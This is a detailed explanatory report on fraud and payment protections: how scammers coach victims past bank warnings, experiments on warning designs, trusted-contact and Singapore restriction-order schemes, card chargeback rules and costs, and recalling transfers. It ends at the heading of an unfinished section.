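Researchers for the British consumer group Which? interviewed 20 victims of APP fraud in the summer of 2022. The group's report, *The Psychology of Scams*, describes two main tactics. The criminals made the payment seem urgent, then guided the victim past the bank's checks.

The urgency came from a threat or from a bargain that was about to disappear. The seller of a PlayStation 5, then in short supply, claimed that ten other people wanted it. A 54-year-old woman, whom Which? calls Ruth, lost £9,000 to a caller who posed as a bank's fraud department and told her that her account was under threat. When Ruth asked how she could know he was genuine, he listed her recent transactions. He then described each payment screen before it appeared, including the fraud warning, and told her how to override the warning. When it appeared, it seemed to confirm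 that he worked for the bank.

A fraudster phoned Aliyah, 19, and told her that a warning would appear on the first instalment and that he would remove it for the next one. The warning did disappear, but only because the payee was no longer new. Another fraudster told a victim not to mention cryptocurrency in the payment reference, which removed a clue the bank might have noticed.

Which? interviewed only people who had lost money, so its research doesn't measure how many others stop when they see a warning. But it does show why a standard warning is a weak defense. A criminal can learn the whole sequence by making an ordinary payment.

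### One victim, three firms and the police

Coaching can get a victim through much more than one warning. Between December 2023 and July 2024, a British man, Mr S, sent about £174,000 to a fake trading firm, according to the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5922437*. (The ombudsman settles disputes between British consumers and financial firms.) The fraudsters had him open accounts with two payment firms, R and W, and move money through them. Those firms and his bank, Halifax, all intervened:

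| Date in 2024 | Intervention | What Mr S did |
|---|---|---|
| January 2 | Halifax questioned a £20,000 payment to R | Said he was just moving his money |
| January 4 | R asked about a payment to a cryptocurrency exchange | Got his answers from the fraudster by chat |
| January 10 | Halifax told him to be truthful about a £25,000 payment, because it couldn't recover the money from a scam | Denied that anyone had told him to lie, and praised the check |
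| January 30 | R closed his account | Turned to W |
| January 31 | Halifax stopped a £20 payment to W and called him into a branch, where police spoke to him for over an hour | Said the money was for a house extension |
| February 4 | W closed his account and told him he was probably the victim of a scam | Found other ways to pay |

In March, after a card payment failed, the fraudster suggested "drug addiction" as the reason for the purchase. Mr S wanted a company name as well, in case the fraud department called. "I just need some details to know what to say," he wrote.

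The fraudsters had told Mr S not to trust the bank. He later complained that the police had questioned him in front of other customers and taken his passport and driving licence, and that this had destroyed his trust in Halifax. The ombudsman didn't accept this, because Mr S had misled the bank before the visit and had ignored R and W. Even so, questioning a customer in public could easily make a fraudster's story about a hostile bank more believable, and using a private room would reduce that risk.

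### Generic and specific warnings

An on-screen warning interferes least with the customer's choice, but it also does little to stop fraud. *Preventing Payments Fraud in the FinTech Era* (Akesson, Gathergood and Quispe-Torreblanca, 2023), a University of Nottingham discussion paper, tested several warning designs on 8,958 British adults. Each participant used an imitation banking app to decide whether to pay a kitchen bill, a Facebook Marketplace seller for a laptop, and a tax demand. One of the three requests was fraudulent and contained clues to the fraud. Participants had an incentive to make the legitimate payments and avoid the fraudulent one.

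The researchers randomly assigned participants to different versions of the app. With warnings like those British banks already used, 22% paid the fraudster. Extra messages, including one about how much the customer could lose, reduced this to about 18%. But those messages had no significant effect when the fraud came third, perhaps because people had stopped paying attention. They also had no effect on the fake tax demand, where fear of the tax authority may have mattered more than fear of losing money.

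Prominent buttons for cancelling the payment, saving it for later or calling the bank worked much better:

| Version of the app | Paid the fraudster | Legitimate payments completed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard warnings | 22% | 57% |
| Standard warnings and the new buttons | 10% | About 43% |
| Warnings mainly on risky payments | No significant change | 65% |
| Warnings mainly on risky payments, and the new buttons | 4% | 50% |

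Targeting the warnings didn't reduce fraud by itself. However, it made the buttons more effective, and more honest payments went through.

A third of the payments in the experiment were fraudulent, far more than any bank sees. Suppose a bank used the best version only for payments its software had flagged, and it again reduced fraudulent payments by 18 percentage points and legitimate ones by 7. Customers would then abandon or postpone about two legitimate payments for every fraud they avoided if the software produced five false positives per fraud, as in Pay.UK's pilot, or about 25 if it produced 63, as in the earlier base-rate example.

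The buttons would probably help coached victims much less. The participants knew that some of the payments might be fraudulent, and they had no fraudster on the phone telling them what to press.

Banks and phone companies also try to educate people before a fraudster contacts them. *Can you spot a scam?* (Kubilay, Raiber and colleagues, 2023) showed 1,000 Kenyans 12 text messages, eight of them scams. Halfway through, a randomly chosen half of the participants read common tips, such as looking out for spelling mistakes, unknown senders and shortened links.

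The tips helped people identify more scams but led them to reject more genuine messages. Without tips, participants correctly classified 69% of the scams and 71% of the genuine messages in the second half. Tips raised accuracy on scams by 8 percentage points and lowered accuracy on genuine messages by 9. One reason participants rejected more genuine messages is that two of the four had features the tips warned about. Participants didn't get significantly better at telling scams from genuine messages, yet they became more confident in their answers.

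More suspicion could still be worthwhile if falling for a scam does much more harm than ignoring a genuine message. But when a bank holds a payment, it needs the customer to respond to its message, so tips that make people ignore the bank will make some holds less effective.

### A conversation with the bank

Bank staff can ask follow-up questions when an answer doesn't make sense. Mr S told Halifax that he preferred W's cashback offers, and the employee asked what cashback had to do with a house extension. This helped the bank recognise that someone might be manipulating him, but it didn't persuade him to stop.

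A more accurate warning may not work either. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5777407* describes a customer, Mr A, who lost just under £9,000 to an investment scam in 2022. His bank had detected that his computer had remote-access software, which fraudsters use to control victims' devices. In two calls, bank staff warned him about the software and about fake brokers who offer to invest for people. Mr A denied that anyone was helping him and went ahead.

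Calls still help some customers. The Channel Islands ombudsman considered the case of a couple whose bank had shown them only an online warning before they made some unusually large payments. It decided a call would probably have stopped the scam, and made the bank refund their full loss, plus interest and lawyers' fees (CIFO's *CS25 Case Study Investment Scams*).

A bank's questions need to suit the scam. In a case described in CIFO's *Ombudsman Decision*, a bank held a customer's £1,075 rental deposit in April 2025, spoke to her, and released it the next day. She later complained that she had lost the money to a fraudster. Someone who thinks a fake apartment is real can truthfully say that nobody has told her to lie. The bank would learn more by asking whether she has been inside the apartment.

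Recent field evidence on these interventions consists mostly of totals. Singapore's police estimate that they and their partners prevented at least S$127.1 million in losses in the first half of 2026 by intervening with victims during scams. Victims lost S$410.6 million in the same period, so the interventions may have saved almost a quarter of the money at risk. However, the estimate has no comparison group, and some of these people might have stopped anyway or paid later by another route. As of January 2025, the police were not tracking how many interventions succeeded or failed (Sun, 2025, *Second Reading of the Protection From Scams Bill*).

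A controlled trial would be better, but Akesson and colleagues estimate that running one in a live payment app might require many millions of payments because fraud is so rare.

An honest customer loses some time and privacy to a call. People may reasonably resent having to justify a gift or a risky investment to their bank. But they still make the decision if the bank sends the money after they answer.

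### Trusted contacts

A trusted contact is someone the customer names in advance. The bank can tell this person about a suspicious payment or ask them to approve it. The contact usually hasn't spent weeks talking to the fraudster.

In April 2026, the Reserve Bank of India proposed that a trusted person approve transfers above ₹50,000 by customers who are 70 or older or have disabilities. Payments to merchants would be exempt. Other individuals could opt in, and covered customers could opt out, but opting out would take effect only 24 hours after they asked. The draft rules published in November still include a trusted-person check.

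Age is a crude guide to who needs this protection. In Singapore, older people made up 14.4% of scam victims in the first half of 2026. Their average loss of S$42,347 was the highest of any age group, which implies that they suffered about a quarter of all losses. A rule for older customers could therefore save a lot of money and still leave out most victims. It would also require a capable 75-year-old to get someone's permission to make a large transfer. That customer can opt out, but a fraudster who has already spent a month deceiving a victim can wait another day.

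The Reserve Bank also acknowledged the legal difficulty of letting a trusted person in effect block a payment from an account in which they have no legal interest. Ireland avoids this by giving trusted contacts no decision-making power. A bank there can contact them if it suspects financial abuse or can't reach the customer.

Moore's *Stopping Advance-Payment Scams in Advance* proposes letting customers restrict their own large payments. When opening an account, they would name a contact and choose a threshold, perhaps $10,000 by default. Any larger payment would wait for between 24 hours and 30 days, unless the contact confirmed sooner that it was legitimate. Customers couldn't change these settings while a large payment was waiting, and changes at other times would take effect only after a delay.

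This respects customers' freedom better than an age rule, because they set the limits before anyone is deceiving them. It could also stop some very costly scams. Moore describes a New York columnist who handed over $50,000 in a shoebox less than 12 hours after a fraudster first called. If these limits had covered cash withdrawals, even the shortest delay would have outlasted the scam.

Moore presented the idea at a security workshop in March 2025, where other researchers pointed out serious problems. An abuser could force their partner to name them as the contact, then block the money the partner needed to leave. A contact could also be travelling when a family has to move money urgently. Moore suggested a specialist company could act as the contact, but agreed the plan was still far from usable.

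Relatives can also believe the fraudster. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5102058*, a man needed £500,000 for a supposed cryptocurrency launch. His parents spoke to the scammer, thought the opportunity was genuine and provided the money. One bank refused to transfer £400,000 of it and called the police, but after further discussion let him move the money.

### Calling the police

Under a British procedure called the Banking Protocol, branch staff can call the police when they suspect a customer is being scammed. A police officer may be more convincing than a bank employee, especially if the fraudster has told the customer that the bank only wants to keep their money.

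But victims don't always believe the police. In 2018, criminals deceived Fiona Philipp and her husband into sending £700,000 from her Barclays account to the United Arab Emirates, according to the UK Supreme Court's *Philipp (Respondent) v Barclays Bank UK PLC (Appellant)* (2023). The law firm Wedlake Bell's *Quincecare Duty Redefined* (2023) adds that a police officer had visited the couple at home and warned them about the fraud. Philipp still went to a branch and authorised the payment.

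Repeated attempts to persuade a victim can work. Sun Xueling, a Singaporean minister, told parliament about a 64-year-old woman who had sent about S$400,000 over two years to a man supposedly working on an oil rig. She kept paying after the police and her family tried to dissuade her, and believed the police only after several more conversations. The police had no power to stop her payments in the meantime. Sun used the case to argue for a new law.

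A police visit is also much harder on an honest customer than a phone call. Halifax agreed to pay Mr S a further £225 for his distress, including over his treatment in the branch, even though its suspicions were correct. Someone making a legitimate payment would have a stronger complaint.

### Singapore's restriction orders

The Protection from Scams Act 2025, in force since July 1, 2025, lets Singapore's police stop people from giving their own money to a scammer. The police do this with a restriction order, which suspends the person's bank transfers, ATM access and credit. The order normally covers the seven main banks, and the police can add others.

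Before issuing an order, the police must have reason to believe that the person will send money to a scammer, hand over cash or borrow for the scammer's benefit. They must also consider the order necessary to protect the person. The government intends these orders as a last resort. If a victim agrees to let a trusted sibling monitor their payments, for example, the police may decide not to issue one.

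An order lasts up to 30 days, and the police can extend it five times, for a total of 180 days. The person can appeal to the Commissioner of Police, whose decision is final. An appeal to someone outside the police would be a stronger safeguard for a power this intrusive.

The police had issued 12 orders by February 15, 2026, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Restriction orders issued under Protection from Scams Act 2025* (2026). Nine were still in force, two had expired, and the police had lifted one because the person was no longer at risk. Sun had expected five to ten orders a month, but the police averaged fewer than two. This fits the government's promise to use the orders rarely, though it could also mean that the police don't hear about some victims.

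People under an order have to apply to withdraw money for daily expenses. Ten of the 12 people did so, and the police approved their requests. An order also stops automatic bill payments. Banks told the government that partial restrictions would require major changes to their systems, and the government decided not to make this a priority. Orders also cover joint accounts, so a spouse may need help from the police to access shared money.

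The first order concerned a 75-year-old woman who had sent about S$600,000 to someone posing as Elon Musk. Her bank raised the alarm in April 2025 when she tried to transfer another S$67,000, and the police issued the order on July 10. According to Mothership's *S'pore woman, 75, thought she was speaking to Elon Musk* (2026), her daughters called the order the best thing that had happened to their family and said that without it their father might not have been able to have heart surgery.

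Even with every extension, an order issued on July 10 would have expired in early January, and she still believed the scammer in March 2026. Her daughters said she had been diagnosed with psychosis in late 2025, so her case is also a poor guide to how far the state should restrict a healthy adult who believes a lie.

About 90% of respondents to the government's consultation supported the law, but a minority worried about personal autonomy. One member of parliament supported the bill but wanted people to be able to opt out if they applied in person, waited 30 days and attended counselling (Poa (2025), in *Speech on Protections from Scams Bill by NCMP Hazel Poa*). Sun replied that the time limit already balanced protection with autonomy, and that if someone still insisted on paying after the order ended, "the responsibility must lie with the individual".

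The case for an opt-out is stronger when people use it before any scam begins, because they are then making a considered choice about their own money. If they can also opt out during a scam, the fraudster will tell them to, and a 30-day wait is short compared with the years that the Musk impersonator spent on his victim. The counselling might help more than the wait.

Victims can also get around an order. It doesn't cover cryptocurrency exchanges, remittance companies or e-wallets, and the 75-year-old tried to use her relatives' accounts. In September 2026, the government proposed amending the same Act to add powers against the scammers' side of the transaction. The police could have a suspected scam account disabled for up to 30 days, with one extension (Goh, 2026, *Second Reading of the Scams (Countermeasures) and Other Matters Bill*). This would stop payments without restricting the victim,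 but only if the police already suspected the account.

### Who bears the loss after an override

Under English law, a bank must generally carry out its customer's instructions, as Fieldfisher's *Supreme Court decision in Barclays v Philipp* explains. Philipp argued that Barclays should have protected her from the consequences of her own instructions. In 2023, the Supreme Court held that the bank owed her no such duty, but let her pursue a claim that it had been too slow to try to recall the money, according to the law firm Travers Smith.

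The ombudsman can be more generous, because it decides what is fair and reasonable. It can order a refund if a bank should have intervened and the intervention would probably have prevented the loss. In Mr S's case, Halifax had missed an international warning about one of the merchants he paid. The ombudsman still refused to order a refund for the scam payments, because if Halifax had intervened, Mr S would probably have gone back to the fraudster for an explanation and found another way to pay.

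Mr S objected that nobody could know how he would have reacted. His chat messages were unusually good evidence against him, but judging cases by how the victim would have reacted has the awkward effect of making a bank less likely to have to pay for its own mistakes when the fraudster has coached the victim thoroughly.

Britain's compulsory refunds for APP victims apply even if the bank did nothing wrong. The main exception for careless customers is based on the Payment Systems Regulator's consumer standard of caution. The regulator expects customers to take account of specific warnings from their bank or the police, report the fraud promptly, answer reasonable questions and agree to a police report. To refuse a refund under this exception, a bank must show that the customer failed to meet the standard through gross negligence. It can't use the exception if the customer's vulnerability made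 it harder to resist the scam. A customer who overrides a warning therefore doesn't automatically lose the refund.

Banks have refused about 3% of claims covered by the rules on this ground, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of the PSR's APP scam policies* (2026). One firm did so in more than 25% of cases, while others never did. Firms also varied in the share of claimants they classified as vulnerable, from 2% to 38%. Two customers who ignore the same warning could therefore get very different results depending on their bank. The 3% is not the refusal rate after an override, because it also includes claims from people who never received a specific warning.

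Suppose Ruth lost her £9,000 under the current rules. Her bank could deduct an excess of up to £100, so she would get back at least £8,900. If the bank proved she had been grossly negligent, she could get nothing. Refunds are compulsory only up to £85,000, so someone who lost £100,000 could still lose £15,000 or slightly more. Some banks voluntarily repay losses above the limit.

The refund rules also exclude transfers to an account the victim controls. Mr S sent much of his money through accounts in his own name, so he probably couldn't recover it under the current rules either. Banks have less to lose from allowing such a transfer, even when they suspect a fraudster will receive the money next.

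## Reversing card payments through chargebacks

A card payer who ignored every warning may still get the money back through a chargeback. The bank approves the payment within seconds, but the payment can be reversed for months because merchants must agree to return the money if they lose a dispute in order to accept cards.

### One $400 dispute

In this invented example, a customer orders a $400 desk from an online shop on June 1, 2026 and pays with a Visa credit card. The shop takes cards through a payment processor, such as Stripe. An acquirer, the bank that connects the shop to Visa, is responsible to Visa for the shop's payments.

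A shop promised to deliver a desk by June 15, but on July 1 the customer tells their bank that it hasn't arrived. According to the payment company SeamlessChex, Visa generally makes banks wait 15 days before filing a dispute about missing goods, and that period has now passed.

| Date | What happens | Who has the $400 |
|---|---|---|
| June 1 | The customer's bank approves the payment, and pays the shop's side within days | The shop; the customer owes their bank $400 |
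| July 1 | The customer's bank files a dispute and gives the customer a provisional credit | The customer's bank, which has taken it back from the shop's side |
| July 31 | The shop responds with a delivery photo | The shop or its processor; the customer keeps the credit for now |
| August 30 | The customer says the photo shows another house, and their bank rejects the shop's evidence | No change |
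| September 29 | The shop stands by its evidence | No change |
| October 9 | The customer's bank asks Visa to arbitrate | No change until Visa decides which side bears the loss |

These are the latest dates Visa would allow. Each side has 30 days to respond at each stage, and the bank then has 10 days to request arbitration, according to Chargeflow, which sells dispute software. The shop usually has less time because its processor sets an earlier deadline. Either side can end the dispute sooner by giving in.

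The shop loses the $400 as soon as the bank files the dispute, months before anyone decides who is right (Holloran, 2026, *Chargebacks Explained*). After the shop responds, some processors return the money while the case continues, and others return it only if the shop wins.

The customer's bank must also meet a deadline under Regulation Z, the United States rules on consumer credit. It must resolve the customer's written complaint within two complete billing cycles and no more than 90 days, which here means by September 29. After that date, the bank can't take back the $400 credit, even if it receives new evidence that the desk arrived, according to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1026.13 Billing error resolution*. If Visa decides for the shop in November, the bank could have to pay for the desk.

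### Time limits under Visa and Mastercard rules

Customers usually have 120 days to dispute a payment, but the limit depends on the reason:

| Reason for the dispute | Visa | Mastercard |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 120 days | Usually 120 days |
| Processing error, such as a wrong amount | 75 to 120 days | Usually 90 days |
| Goods or services not received | 120 days from the expected delivery, up to 540 days after the payment | Usually 120 days, but up to 540 in some cases |

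The Mastercard limits come mainly from *Mastercard Chargeback Time Limit*, a guide by Chargebacks911, which helps merchants with disputes. *Dispute timeframes*, by the payment processor Adyen, gives the 540-day maximum for both networks and mentions pre-orders and travel as typical cases.

Counting the chargeback deadline from the expected delivery date gives customers time to discover that they won't get what they paid for. Someone who pays in January for a trip in December can't know in May whether the airline will still be operating when the trip is due. A fixed delay before paying the merchant would have to last almost a year to offer the same protection.

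### Legal rights on credit and debit cards

The networks' rules are private contracts, which the networks can change. Customers also have rights under the law, and those rights are much stronger for credit cards than for debit cards.

Regulation Z lets a credit-card customer dispute a "billing error", which includes an unauthorised charge and goods that came late, in the wrong quantity or not at all. The customer has 60 days to do so after the bank sends the first statement showing the charge, and doesn't have to contact the shop first. The bank doesn't have to give a provisional credit, but the effect is similar because the customer doesn't have to pay the disputed amount during the investigation and the bank can't report it as overdue.

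The billing-error rules don't cover the quality of goods that the customer has accepted. For complaints about quality, CFPB's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions* lets customers raise their claim against the shop with the card issuer if they have first tried to settle it with the shop. The purchase must normally cost more than $50 and take place in the customer's home state or within 100 miles of their address, and the customer can withhold only what they still owe on it. State law decides where an online purchase takes place, so a customer who orders a desk from a distant shop and finds it defective can't count on this right.

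A debit card takes money directly from the customer's account, so waiting for a decision is harder. Regulation E, which covers electronic transfers, gives the bank 10 business days to investigate an error. For a debit-card purchase, the bank can take up to 90 days if it gives the customer a provisional credit to spend in the meantime (Benton, 2025, *Error Resolution Procedures Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E*). If the customer says a payment was unauthorised, the bank has to prove that it was authorised. But the regulation's list of errors doesn't include problems with goods, so a debit-card customer whose order never arrives has to rely on the card network's rules or pursue the shop.

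Customers who report a theft late may still have limited liability. *Error Resolution and Liability Limitations Under Regulations E and Z* (Sonbuchner, 2021) describes a customer who loses a debit card and notices the same day. A thief spends $400 the next day, but the customer doesn't tell the bank until 84 days after it sent the statement. The bank no longer has to follow the timetable for investigating errors, but the customer's liability is still limited to $50. Regulation Z also caps liability for credit cards at $50, and the customer owes nothing if the thief used only the card number online.

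Britain's *Consumer Credit Act 1974* gives credit-card customers a broader right. Under section 75, the lender is liable together with the shop if the shop breaks its contract or misrepresents what it is selling. The claim can exceed the price. If a faulty £400 washing machine floods a kitchen, for example, the customer can also claim for the damage to the kitchen. The lender can seek to recover its loss from the shop, but is likely to get little if the shop is bankrupt.

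Section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act 1974 covers only items priced above £100 and up to £30,000, and it doesn't cover debit cards because no lender finances the purchase. The government plans to repeal much of the Act, but HM Treasury's *Policy statement on reform of the Consumer Credit Act 1974* (2026) leaves section 75 unchanged for now because it is complex and any change could have wide effects.

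A customer's protection therefore depends on both the card and the complaint:

| Source of protection | Goods never arrive | Accepted goods are defective | Customer's deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa and Mastercard rules | Yes | Yes | Usually 120 days |
| Regulation Z billing errors (credit cards) | Yes | No | 60 days after the statement |
| Regulation E (debit cards) | No | No | 60 days after the statement |
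| Section 75 (UK credit) | Yes | Yes, if the defect breaches the contract | None in the section itself |

### Mistakes that fit no category

Under Regulation Z, a payment is unauthorised if someone without actual, implied or apparent authority used the card and the cardholder got no benefit. This covers payments by a thief who obtained the card by fraud, but not payments by a relative or colleague who had permission to use the card and exceeded it. A parent who lends a teenager a card to buy $40 shoes is liable if the teenager buys $400 headphones, unless the parent had told the bank beforehand that the teenager may no longer use the card. The same distinction matters when an AI agent overspends.

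A cardholder who authorised a payment may still have grounds for a chargeback if the seller failed to deliver what it promised. Visa's merchant guidelines have separate dispute categories for goods that never arrived, goods that were defective or not as described, counterfeits and misrepresentation (Visa, 2024).

A customer's own mistake may not justify a chargeback. Suppose a $400 desk arrives on time and matches its description, but the customer measured the room wrongly. The shop may accept a return, but the customer has no grounds for a chargeback. The same is true of someone who books a non-refundable hotel for the wrong month or types $400 instead of $40 when making a donation. If the merchant had entered the wrong amount, the customer could dispute it as a processing error.

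Chargebacks may not help fraud victims when the seller is genuine. For example, a fraudster may persuade someone to buy cryptocurrency by card from a real exchange and then send it to the fraudster. A chargeback would probably fail because the exchange delivered what the customer bought. If the victim had paid a fake shop directly, they could claim that the goods never arrived.

### What a chargeback costs the shop

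A chargeback can cost a merchant more than the sale was worth. *Why a dispute costs $229 on a $129 pair of shoes* (Ross, 2026) itemises a $228.87 loss for a shop that can't prove delivery: the $129 refund, $70 for the shoes, $11 for shipping, a $3.87 card fee and a $15 dispute fee. The shop doesn't get the dispute fee back even if it wins.

That total counts the shoes twice, because the $129 price was supposed to cover their cost. The shop is $99.87 worse off than if the customer had never placed the order, and $144 worse off than if the customer had paid and kept the shoes. It expected a $44.13 profit on the order, so it needs more than two similar, undisputed sales to recover the $99.87.

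Contesting a dispute also takes time and money. Merchants surveyed for *Chargebacks* (2026), a white paper Mastercard commissioned from Javelin Strategy & Research, reported spending an average of $46 on outside fees and $82 internally per chargeback. If a shop could avoid all $128 by giving up, it should contest the $400 dispute only if it had at least a 32% chance of winning. For the $129 shoes, it would have to be almost certain of winning. A shop would bear some of the cost even if it gave up, so the real thresholds are lower, but they still help explain why merchants let some false claims go. The survey covered only subscription and online merchants with annual revenue of at least $100 million, and a small shop's costs could be quite different.

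Merchants don't bear every loss. When a thief uses a counterfeit card in a physical shop, card networks generally assign the loss to whichever side, the merchant or the card issuer, lacked chip technology. A shop that reads the chip is usually protected. An online shop can't read the chip, so it depends more on other evidence.

### Reserves and delayed payouts

A chargeback works only if someone can return the money. Disputes over undelivered goods and services increased sharply when merchants went bankrupt during the COVID-19 pandemic, according to Visa's *Updates and clarifications to dispute rule language*. When a merchant can't pay, the acquirer must, unless its contract with the processor makes the processor liable. To protect themselves, processors may keep part of a merchant's takings in reserve.

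Suppose a furniture shop takes $100,000 a month by card, and its processor holds 10% of each payment in reserve for six months. The reserve grows to $60,000 and then stays there, because each month the processor releases $10,000 and withholds another $10,000. If the shop borrows at 10% a year to replace that money, the reserve costs it $6,000 a year, or 0.5% of its sales.

The shop waits six months for a tenth of the money from its sales, even though its customers' banks have paid in full. This is delayed settlement, but the customers notice nothing. The delay resembles a cooling-off period more than a hold on a suspicious payment, because the processor withholds part of every sale.

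Holding a reserve for six months is long enough for most disputes about a desk due within two months. It may be far too short for a shop that takes payment a year before delivery, since some customers have up to 540 days to dispute a payment. If that shop failed with $200,000 of undelivered orders, a $60,000 reserve would cover only 30% of them. The processor could withhold more money for longer, but doing so might leave an honest new business without enough cash to make its furniture.

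Visa's Acquirer Monitoring Program gives acquirers another reason to watch merchants closely. It divides the total number of fraud reports and disputes by the number of settled payments, according to PayPal's *Fall 2025 Release Guide* (2025). The limit for a merchant is 1.5%. For an acquirer, Visa considers 0.5% "above standard" and 0.7% "excessive", according to Digital Transactions' *A Year into VAMP, Visa Issues New Dispute Resolution Tools* (2026). An acquirer may therefore want to charge a merchant more, or drop it, well before the merchant reaches its own limit.

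The formula can count one payment twice, once when the bank reports it as fraud and again when the customer disputes it. A merchant with 200,000 payments a month would reach 1.5% with 3,000 disputes that banks didn't report as fraud, or with 1,500 that they did.

### How many disputes there are and who wins

Visa processed 106 million disputes worldwide in 2025, 35% more than in 2019 (Visa (2026)). Disputes therefore grew by about 5% a year. Card payments have grown too, so customers may not be disputing a larger share of them. The Federal Reserve's payments study, which Sonbuchner cites, found that the number of American card payments rose 29% between 2015 and 2018.

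Americans filed 158 million card disputes in 2025, up 29% since 2021, according to a *Bloomberg Businessweek* article summarised in Toohey's *Bloomberg calls chargebacks "friendly fraud"* (2026). This is more than Visa's worldwide total, but the American figure covers all cards and probably includes complaints that banks and merchants settled before they reached a network.

Mastercard's white paper puts the value of chargebacks in 2025 at $34 billion. The fraud-prevention company ClearSale cites a Mastercard forecast that the annual number of chargebacks will grow 24% to 324 million by 2028, which implies about 260 million now. If the two figures cover the same disputes, the average chargeback is worth about $130, almost exactly what merchants in the survey said they spent handling one.

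Customers win about 90% of disputes, according to the white paper. Merchants don't contest every case, so this figure doesn't measure how many complaints are justified. Banks also have a commercial reason to side with their customers. Among the card issuers surveyed, 76% saw customers use their cards more after winning a dispute that didn't involve fraud.

### False claims by genuine cardholders

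Customers mainly abuse chargebacks by receiving the goods and disputing the payment anyway. Merchants often call this "friendly fraud", but the term also covers honest mistakes. *Chargeback fraud* (Pritchett, 2026) separates buyers who lie from those who don't recognise a charge or don't realise that a relative used the card. A forgotten subscription, or a shop that appears on the statement under an unfamiliar company name, can easily lead to a mistaken claim.

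Banks often can't tell whether a customer disputing a payment is lying or confused, so it is hard to know how common deliberate abuse is. In the Javelin survey, 77% of merchants thought it was too easy to dispute a payment. This answer is fairly predictable because merchants pay for disputes, but they may still be right.

Some of the card networks' countermeasures are meant to prevent mistaken disputes. Visa's Order Insight, for example, shows customers details of a purchase so that they can recognise it. This seems useful for everyone, since an honest customer who remembers the purchase has no reason to continue the dispute.

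Visa's Compelling Evidence 3.0 also helps merchants prove that a fraud claim is false by letting them link the disputed payment to the customer's earlier purchases. Suppose the customer bought a $90 lamp from the same shop in January and never disputed it. If the desk order came from the same internet address and went to the same home, the shop has good evidence that the same person placed both orders. Since April 2026, merchants have been able to share this evidence through Order Insight before a dispute begins. Visa has also updated the rules for disputes processed from October 24, 2026, according to the payment company RapidCents. Evidence of earlier purchases applies only to claims that a thief made the payment. If the customer falsely says that the desk never arrived, the shop still needs proof of delivery.

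Visa also pressures banks. In the United States, it charges an issuer $5 for each dispute above its threshold if the issuer's ratio of disputes to sales exceeds 150% of the regional average, according to Chargebacks911's *Visa Chargeback Rules*. Banks could do more themselves. A fifth of the financial institutions in the Javelin survey didn't track how many payments each customer disputed, and most of those said they didn't want to inconvenience customers.

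Consumers object that these measures treat them as suspects when a chargeback may be their only practical remedy, for example against a company that ignores their emails. Mastercard's white paper reports that 75% of customers go to their bank without contacting the merchant, and that merchants resolve 75% of the complaints they receive directly. It estimates that disputes would fall by 50% to 60% if everyone contacted the merchant first. This estimate is probably too high, because people who contact the merchant are more likely to have a problem it can fix, such as a late parcel. Someone who doesn't recognise the merchant's name has good reason to call the bank.

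Evidence from earlier purchases can also mislead. A thief who breaks into a customer's shopping account may use the same saved address, and an abusive partner may use the same computer. In 2019, the CFPB, an American regulator, took action against USAA Federal Savings Bank for rejecting claims because the customer had previously authorised payments to the same merchant. It found that in numerous cases a reasonable review of the bank's own records would have shown that the customer was right. Sonbuchner adds that, for disputes about payday loans, USAA staff warned customers that they could lose their accounts and that lying to a bank could lead to 30 years in prison. Such warnings may deter some false claims, but they would also frighten many honest customers.

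A merchant with matching records may win against the bank under Visa's rules, but the law still requires the bank to investigate its customer's claim properly. If the bank can't show that the customer authorised a debit payment, it must refund the customer and may have to bear the loss itself.

### Why bank transfers are different

Most people who receive a bank transfer haven't agreed to return the money if the payer complains, and no processor holds back part of it as a reserve. To make every transfer reversible for 120 days, banks would have to withhold some of the money people receive as wages or rent, or cover the loss themselves when a reversal fails.

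In the United States, Regulation E's error rules don't cover wire transfers, and for the electronic transfers they do cover, they don't help a customer who knowingly sends $400 for a desk that never arrives. In Britain, Section 75 doesn't cover a transfer from the customer's own money, because no lender is involved. Britain's compulsory refunds for authorised push payment (APP) fraud are closer to a chargeback, but they don't cover an ordinary dispute with a genuine seller.

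## Recalling and freezing transfers after they have been sent

Once a bank transfer has gone through, the payer's bank can only ask for the money back, and it may get nothing if the recipient has already moved it. The receiving bank therefore has to freeze the money quickly, and the banks can decide later who should have it.

### From the recall to the return

Suppose a company pays a $50,000 invoice and learns the next morning that a criminal had changed the account number on it. The company tells its bank, which sends a recall to the receiving bank. If any of the money is left, the receiving bank can freeze it while investigating. If the bank finds fraud, it returns the frozen money.

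A receiving bank that freezes or returns a transfer takes a risk, because the account holder might be an honest supplier who could sue. It may want the payer's bank to promise to cover any loss from such a lawsuit. The FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process* says victims should ask their bank for this promise, known as a letter of indemnity or a hold harmless letter, when they request the recall.

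Banks that use Pix, Brazil's instant payment system, must generally include a clause in their customer contracts that lets them freeze and take back money from a suspected fraud without asking for the account holder's consent each time. Customers who refuse the clause can't have an account, according to the Banco Central do Brasil's guide to Pix returns, *Guia de implementação dos procedimentos de devolução no Pix*.

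### Why the first hours matter most

In the earlier mule example, a victim's 1,000 arrived at 2 p.m. With invented times for the later steps, the table shows how much a freeze would catch:

| Time of the freeze | What the criminals have done since the previous row | Left in the first account | Left in all the mule accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:10 p.m. | Nothing yet | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2:50 p.m. | Sent 400 to a second mule and 350 to a third | 250 | 1,000 |
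| 4 p.m. | Withdrawn the 400 in cash and sent the last 250 to a fourth mule | 0 | 600 |
| 6 p.m. | Bought cryptocurrency with the 350 | 0 | 250 |
| 10 a.m. the next day | Withdrawn the 250 in cash | 0 | 0 |

If the banks can freeze only the first account, a victim who reports the fraud at 4 p.m. gets nothing back. Tracing the money through the other accounts could still save 600. But tracing gains only a few hours, so it doesn't help someone who takes a week to realise what has happened.

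It isn't clear how closely real cases follow this pattern. The FBI and the authorities in Singapore and Brazil publish totals, but nobody seems to publish recovery rates broken down by how long victims took to report.

Many victims take far longer than a day to notice the fraud. In 2025, the FBI contacted 3,780 people who were losing money to cryptocurrency investment scams, and 78% of them didn't know they were being scammed, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026). Any money they had sent weeks earlier was probably out of a bank's reach. Victims of account takeover may notice sooner, but their banks can have many more transfers to recall. The FBI describes cases with 50 or more simultaneous transfers to accounts at several banks.

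### The FBI's freezing process

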